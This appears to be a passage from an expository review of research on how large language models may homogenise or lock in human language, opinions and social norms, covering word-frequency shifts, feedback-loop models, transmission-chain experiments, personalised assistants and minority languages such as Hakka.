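Showing that models have changed a society's norms is much harder than showing that people say "delve" more often. Yakura and colleagues had monthly data on thousands of words for six years before ChatGPT, but researchers have nothing similar for norms. They can compare the survey of everyday behaviour in 90 societies with one from about twenty years earlier, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether a change began in late 2022. Researchers would need to ask the same questions every few months, in groups that use chatbots heavily and groups that don't.

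*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. This could be because people have changed how they write or because models now write more of the text. Either way, the similarity doesn't show that people have taken on the models' social norms, because people who write alike may still disagree about what behaviour is acceptable.

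The best candidate for a new norm may be a rule against sounding like a chatbot. People aren't judged for saying "mug" instead of "cup", but Yakura and colleagues suggest that people may now associate "delve" with low skill or careless use of AI. If speakers avoid the word because they expect others to think less of them for using it, they are following a norm that didn't exist before ChatGPT. People would have developed this norm by reacting against a model's habit rather than copying it. The decline in the use of "delve" is consistent with this, but the researchers didn't measure whether listeners disapprove of the word or whether speakers expect them to.

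### What difference does capability make?

None of the experiments on words, writing or opinions compared weaker and stronger models, so they can't show whether people copy more capable models more. The best evidence about newer models is how much they change the odds of "delve" appearing in a research abstract they revise.

| Model | Change in the odds of "delve" |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | × 380 |
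| GPT-4 Turbo | × 100 |
| GPT-4o | × 40 |
| GPT-5 | × 0.7 |

GPT-5 uses "delve" slightly less than people do, and it no longer overuses most of the other telltale words. A model with fewer verbal quirks has fewer to pass on, but that doesn't mean more capable models have less influence. "Delve" was useful to researchers because it was so conspicuous. A model that writes in a more ordinary style could shift people's opinions just as much while leaving fewer traces in their vocabulary. OpenAI may also have reduced the overuse deliberately after people noticed it, in which case the change reflects a design decision more than general ability.

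More capable models could influence their users less in some ways. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o before their experiment, it gave Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian details. A model that recognised the context sooner would suggest pizza and Christmas to Indian writers less often. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that voice assistants lead some people to soften their accents. If people do this because the software misunderstands them, better speech recognition would remove the pressure to change how they speak.

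A model doesn't have to be very capable to change people's opinions, though, since GPT-3 did so in 2023. How many people use a model may matter more. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, millions of people talked to the same model, GPT-3.5. Yakura and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulation in which speakers copy words from their connections, except for one speaker who never changes its word. When that speaker had many connections instead of an ordinary number, with nothing else changed, its word spread much further and reached speakers who had no direct contact with it.

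## Could exchange between people and models make norms more alike or hold them in place?

Developers train a model on people's writing, the model's answers influence what people write next, and developers train another model on that writing. Mathematical models show that this loop could make people more alike and could also slow changes in norms. There is little evidence yet that either is happening outside experiments. The two risks need different remedies because giving everyone a personal model could preserve variety but make each person slower to change.

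### A loop that doesn't need retraining

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, point out that the social half of this loop would run even if developers never retrained a model. For example, an office worker might copy a polite refusal from a chatbot, and her colleagues might copy it from her until the whole department refuses requests in the same way. They cite estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and helped write about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases by the end of that year.

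Copying matters more if models' output is less varied than the text they learned from. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), summarising earlier studies, reports that it is, and that researchers most often identify post-training as the main cause. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes three loops now running at once: models train on earlier models' output, post-training reduces the variety of their concepts, and speakers adopt models' vocabulary.

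Liapis and Panagopoulos add that a shared phrase isn't yet a norm. The office has a new norm only when people start to think the old way of refusing is rude.

Suppose two regions greet guests differently. If both end up with the same greeting, their norms have become more alike. If each keeps its own greeting long after younger people would otherwise have dropped it, the norms still differ but change has slowed.

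### Moving a tenth of the way

If people differ in how strictly they judge lateness, and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards one shared model's answer in each round, the difference between any two people shrinks by 10% per round. After ten rounds, about 35% of the original difference remains (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Ordinary life also creates new differences. Suppose each round adds independent variation with a standard deviation one-fifth of the original spread. The table compares the results for a single shared model and for personal models that match their users perfectly and so don't shift their norms.

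| Round | Shared model | Shared model, with fresh variation | Perfectly matched personal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 55% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 47% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 46% | 100% |

When people's lives keep adding new variation, the spread settles at about 46% of its original size. The pull towards the model weakens as people become more alike, until it removes variation only as fast as new variation appears.

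By round 20, though, only 12% of the original differences remain, and most of the variety is new. If the same happened to customs, a survey that measured only the amount of variety would miss the loss of old regional traditions.

### What happens when people have preferences of their own

In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) use a more realistic model, in which each writer has a fixed preferred style. A style is a set of probabilities for features such as words and sentence structures. In each round, a writer's current style moves part of the way towards a mixture of their preferred style and the language model's.

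Let *c* be the weight of the model's style in that mixture. Let *p* be the degree of personalisation, from 0 (the model learns from everyone) to 1 (it learns only from its own user). If *c* is the same for all writers, the share of the difference between two writers' preferred styles that survives is:

share = (1 − *c*) / (1 − *p* × *c*)

| Weight on the model's style | Shared model (*p* = 0) | Partly personal (*p* = 2/3) | Fully personal (*p* = 1) |
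|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% | 100% |

Writers who adapt faster reach the same point sooner. Their preferences maintain variety, as fresh variation did in the simpler example, with the advantage that the original differences last.

Retraining a shared model on its users' writing doesn't reduce the share of their stylistic variation that survives, as long as everyone conforms equally. Retraining only changes the style they are drawn towards, which is the model's own if the model never learns from them and a weighted average of their preferred styles if it is retrained.

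Writers who conform less have more influence on the retrained model, because their writing stays closer to what they prefer. A writer with a *c* of 0.5 has five times the influence of one with a *c* of 0.9. In simulations where writers differed in this way, a retrained shared model left less variety than a fixed one. Full personalisation left about three times as much variety as no personalisation (0.171 against 0.057 on the researchers' measure).

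Thejaswi and colleagues also consider why people would conform to a model's style. In their account, writers gain from being easy to read and from standing out, and lose by giving up their own voice. But a writer who adopts the model's style also makes it harder for others to stand out, and has no reason to consider that effect on them. Suppose readability is worth 3, one's own voice 1 and standing out 1. Each writer's best choice is then to give the model's style two thirds of the weight, although everyone would be better off if they all gave it half. If nobody cares about standing out, conforming is useful standardisation.

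These results follow from the theory's assumptions, and the simulations use invented writers. No one has measured *c* for real users. The theory is also about style, which a writer can keep alone. Norms can behave differently because some depend on other people. For example, the custom of insisting three times on paying the bill needs a second person who knows when to give in.

### The lock-in hypothesis

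A group can also become too sure of its norms. You might tell a chatbot that wedding guests should give cash, and its developer might train the next version on conversations like yours. When the new version recommends cash, you take this as independent confirmation, though it partly reflects your own opinion.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse this double counting with a Bayesian model, meaning one in which people update their beliefs according to how reliable they think each piece of evidence is. Everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity from noisy observations. A language model combines its users' beliefs and reports the result, and the users treat it as new evidence. The group almost surely fails to settle on the true value if:

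(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b* > 1

Here *N* − 1 is the number of users, *a* is how much the language model trusts each user, and *b* is how much each user trusts the model. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, *a* and *b* only have to be slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. Below it, new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth.

Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but that depends on the model's confidence growing with every user. If the model gave all its users together only as much weight as one person, *a* would be 1/(*N* − 1), and lock-in would require users to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each source less as a group grows.

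The theory applies best to beliefs about what others approve of, which help to keep norms in place. A group can be wrong about the share of people who accept a behaviour, whereas the norm itself has no true value.

In the simulations, 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model, which summarised what all of them believed. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics converged near one end of the scale. The simulations show how the mechanism could work in language, but they are weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents had no families, no memories of real events and no new evidence.

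The usage data come from WildChat, which records about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree and measured the distances between them in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The timing is better evidence, because the trend in variety turned downward at all three points where the site switched to a newer version. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss, but only two did so clearly.

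This evidence is suggestive, but the researchers aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract a narrower set of requests. People's questions to a chatbot also don't reveal everything they believe. The data are therefore much stronger evidence of a change in how people used ChatGPT than of a change in what they believed, and they don't measure whether any belief had become hard to reverse.

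Developers may be able to weaken the loop by training models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated exchange in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), this reduced drift and two related errors by 65% to 91%. The approach would be harder to apply with real users, who seldom mention where they got an opinion.

### Stories, strategies and repeated retelling

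Psychologists have long studied transmission by having each person in a chain retell what the previous one said. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), the theory of such chains predicts that the content will drift towards what the learners already expected. If every link is the same model, the content would drift towards that model's defaults.

Experiments from 2024 showed that groups of models could develop different strategies from similar beginnings. In Vallinder and Hughes (2024), *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 12 agents played a game in which a recipient gets twice what a donor gives up. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups developed detailed rules for punishing free riders, while GPT-4o groups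 became less trusting. Groups using the same model also diverged, apparently because they had started with different strategies. These models are now old, but the results show that repeated copying doesn't always lead to the same norm.

Vallinder and Hughes describe another 2024 experiment, in which models passed stories along and the stories became more alike in denser networks.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, examined which parts of a text remain after models relay it. They passed texts through chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, told each copy to share the important parts with the next, and repeated every chain 100 times.

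| | Original | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and other details kept from a news story | 26 | 8.8 |
| Range of certainty across ten texts (10-point scale) | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Viewpoints kept from a text about privacy | 3 | 0.91 |
| Texts on privacy that acknowledged trade-offs | 100% | 59% |

Both cautious and overconfident texts moved towards moderate confidence, as the theory of chains would predict. In the news story, place names always remained, while hedges and quotations soon disappeared. The text about privacy gradually changed from a description of what different people think into a framework for thinking about it. A passage about a custom could lose its meaning in the same way if "some families object, others don't" became a list of three principles for guests.

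Most of the viewpoints and details disappeared within 20 steps, so the loss doesn't require a chain of 100 models, whose output few people will ever read. However, the instruction asked for only the important parts, which encourages cutting, and viewpoints were counted by keywords, so the count may have missed some that were paraphrased well. Readers found the final versions more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them and thought them less balanced.

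### Training on a predecessor's answers

Relaying a text does not change the model, but training on it can. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each new version on the previous version's output.

The trait usually stayed the same or faded. It grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs that used documents instead of conversations, and models with a stronger trait also tended to write less coherently. It grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers. When each cycle restarted from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared.

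That is reassuring about runaway exaggeration but less so about slower change. With enough examples, one trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without weakening. If a mild preference for one way of apologising lasted that long, every new version would recommend it. The experiments used fairly small models and none of the traits was a social norm, so they offer only an analogy for how norms might persist.

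### Putting people back in the chain

People change the outcome, though not always in the same direction. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, had 879 people and GPT-4o rewrite short stories over 25 rounds. Every network began with a story about a man who has lost his key. Model-only networks started out with the most varied stories but drifted towards a few themes, many of them about the cosmos. People kept the man, his cat and his key. Networks that were half human became more varied over time and ended with more varied stories than the model-only networks.

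In this experiment, all-human networks had the least varied stories on average, perhaps because people took the request to elaborate on the story seriously. By contrast, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that all-human chains produced more varied stories than all-AI chains when each chain planned, drafted and revised a story from a writing prompt. Adding one person to an otherwise all-AI chain helped most when that person planned the story, because the extra variety survived the models' later drafts and the stories stayed as creative as those written by AI alone. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) found that people working alone made the most varied guesses in a word-guessing game (0.86 on a scale up to 1), followed by mixed groups (0.58) and groups of models (0.37).

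Stories and guesses reward novelty, which many norms discourage. An experiment on biased judgement comes closer to the loop that worries people, in which models learn from people and then influence them. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained a model on people's slightly biased judgements. The bias rose from 53% in the people to 65% in the model. New participants who interacted with the model moved from 50% to 61%, while a similar chain of people only didn't amplify the bias. This is good evidence that one round of the loop can strengthen a small bias in people, but it doesn't show what repeated rounds would do or whether the same would happen with norms.

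The same review mentions an experiment in which AI agents introduced a counterintuitive problem-solving strategy that only about 1 in 600 people found alone. The strategy then survived through four generations of human players with no AI involved, so people can evidently maintain a habit that began with a machine.

### Would an accurate model be harmless?

Today's models understate the differences between societies and miss many changes in norms, so a feedback loop between people and models could spread these mistakes. A model without these mistakes would seem harmless, since its answers would only repeat what its users and their neighbours already think.

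This argument is strongest where people misjudge one another, as the landlords did when they underestimated one another's tolerance of unmarried couples. A chatbot that told them how tolerant other landlords were might free them to do what they already wanted. An accurate description would then speed up change by removing a false belief that held the norm in place.

But an accurate description can also discourage dissent, if dissenters had overestimated how many people agree with them. Youngblood and colleagues note that people conform to how common a view appears to be, and that repeated exposure can make a rare view look like the majority's. If 10 of 100 employees think it is fine to skip the office party but believe that 40 colleagues agree, learning the true figure may persuade them to keep quiet. If 40 think it is fine but each believes that only 10 do, the true figure may encourage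 them to stay at home.

New norms usually start with a minority, so it matters if dissenters fall silent. A minority of about a quarter of a group can be enough to change a convention, but fewer minorities might reach that size if people heard the majority view every time they asked a model for advice. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that losing deviant views harms everyone, including the minorities who hold them, because the margins of society have long been a source of creative work.

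An accurate picture of someone's values can also become outdated. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model personal assistants that learn their users' values and act on them faithfully. Because the assistant learns from the user's past, it pulls the user slightly towards their earlier values, while experience pulls them towards values that suit present conditions, which keep changing.

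When conditions change steadily, users always lag somewhat behind. If *s* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *u* is the speed at which it updates its picture of the user, the model's equations imply that the assistant multiplies this delay by 1 + *s*/*u*. With *s* = 0.1, the delay doubles at *u* = 0.1 and becomes six times as long at *u* = 0.02. It grows by only 10% if the assistant updates completely in every round (*u* = 1), so an accurate picture of the user does help if it is up to date.

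The user may not notice the delay. In this model, people keep using an assistant as long as it matches their own values, even if both have fallen behind everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Personal models preserve differences in Thejaswi and colleagues' theory and can slow change in this one. Neither team has fitted its equations to data. Slower change isn't always bad, since a person may have good moral reasons to resist a change that suits present conditions.

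A model could reduce the risk by describing a norm more fully. If it said "about 55% disapprove, and fewer than ten years ago" instead of "people here disapprove," the norm would sound less settled and dissenters would learn that others share their view. The model would need to know the proportions and the trend, and its post-training must not have taught it to present a narrow majority's view as the only answer.

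Even an accurate AI description of a culture would become part of that culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues that AI both reflects culture and drives it. As tools for measuring a culture become more precise, the paper argues, predictions about its future become less reliable, because people also use those tools to act within it. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's advice on how to dress for a funeral slightly changes what the next survey will find.

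### Writing, print and the game of Go

Earlier technologies have also affected what people had in common. As Liapis and Panagopoulos report, Farrell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are social and cultural technologies, like writing, print, bureaucracies and markets. On this view, a model's effect on norms depends less on whether it resembles a human mind than on how people and institutions use it. A model that a company uses to rewrite every letter of complaint may change manners more than a much more capable model that few people consult.

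Language models produce new wording, while some of these technologies, such as recommendation systems, select from what people have already made. Recommendation systems also tailor their selections to each user, so researchers have worried about many small echo chambers. Qiu and colleagues describe today's language models as learning mostly from all users together, which could create a single large echo chamber. Systematic reviews still disagree about how much recommendation systems create echo chambers, despite years of data, so a quick answer about language models is unlikely.

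Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of four centuries of games of Go, which found only a modest, short-lived disruption after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals did begin to depart from the standard openings, but those openings did not disappear as many people had expected. Openings had been most varied in the early 1980s and were already becoming more alike as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Researchers studying norms with data only from 2022 onward could similarly misattribute to chatbots a convergence that began decades earlier.

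### What keeps norms different or lets them change

People sometimes resist habits they associate with models. Many speakers dropped "delve" once it sounded like AI, and a community could reject a model's manners for the same reason. But people can only do this when they recognise a habit as the model's, which is harder with a tone of voice than with a conspicuous word.

Communities give people something to follow besides the model. If a village's custom pulls its members three times as strongly as the model does, they end up keeping three quarters of what distinguishes them. But something independent of the model has to maintain the custom, such as a ritual, a text or grandparents who don't use chatbots. Neighbours who consult the same model and copy one another would drift together. Tomašev and colleagues' analysis similarly finds that strong social influence can erase differences between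 groups.

Competition between models could also help preserve variety. Youngblood and colleagues report that combining different models in one network preserved some variety in stories. They also point out that partly connected groups can reach complex innovations that fully connected groups miss, because their members don't all settle on the same solution early. Having models from several companies helps less when the models make the same errors, as they did when judging everyday behaviour in the United States.

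Chatbots could either weaken or strengthen the use of minority languages. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) discusses Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. If a chatbot handles Hakka badly, speakers may switch to a dominant language to get things done, leaving less new Hakka text for later models to learn from. A better chatbot could help people learn, work and write in Hakka.

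Language models could also make Hakka less distinctive. Chang cites a study of more than 880,000 texts in which rewriting by language models kept the main content but weakened cues to the writer's identity. A model that had learned mostly standardised Hakka could likewise keep a sentence's meaning but replace a local kinship term or a polite expression. Chang therefore proposes that communities have real authority over which varieties a system uses and how developers correct it.

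So far this is a framework with eight propositions to test, and Chang reports no measured effect on Hakka. Any test would have to measure more than the amount of Hakka online, because that could rise as machines write more of it, even if fewer families speak it at home.
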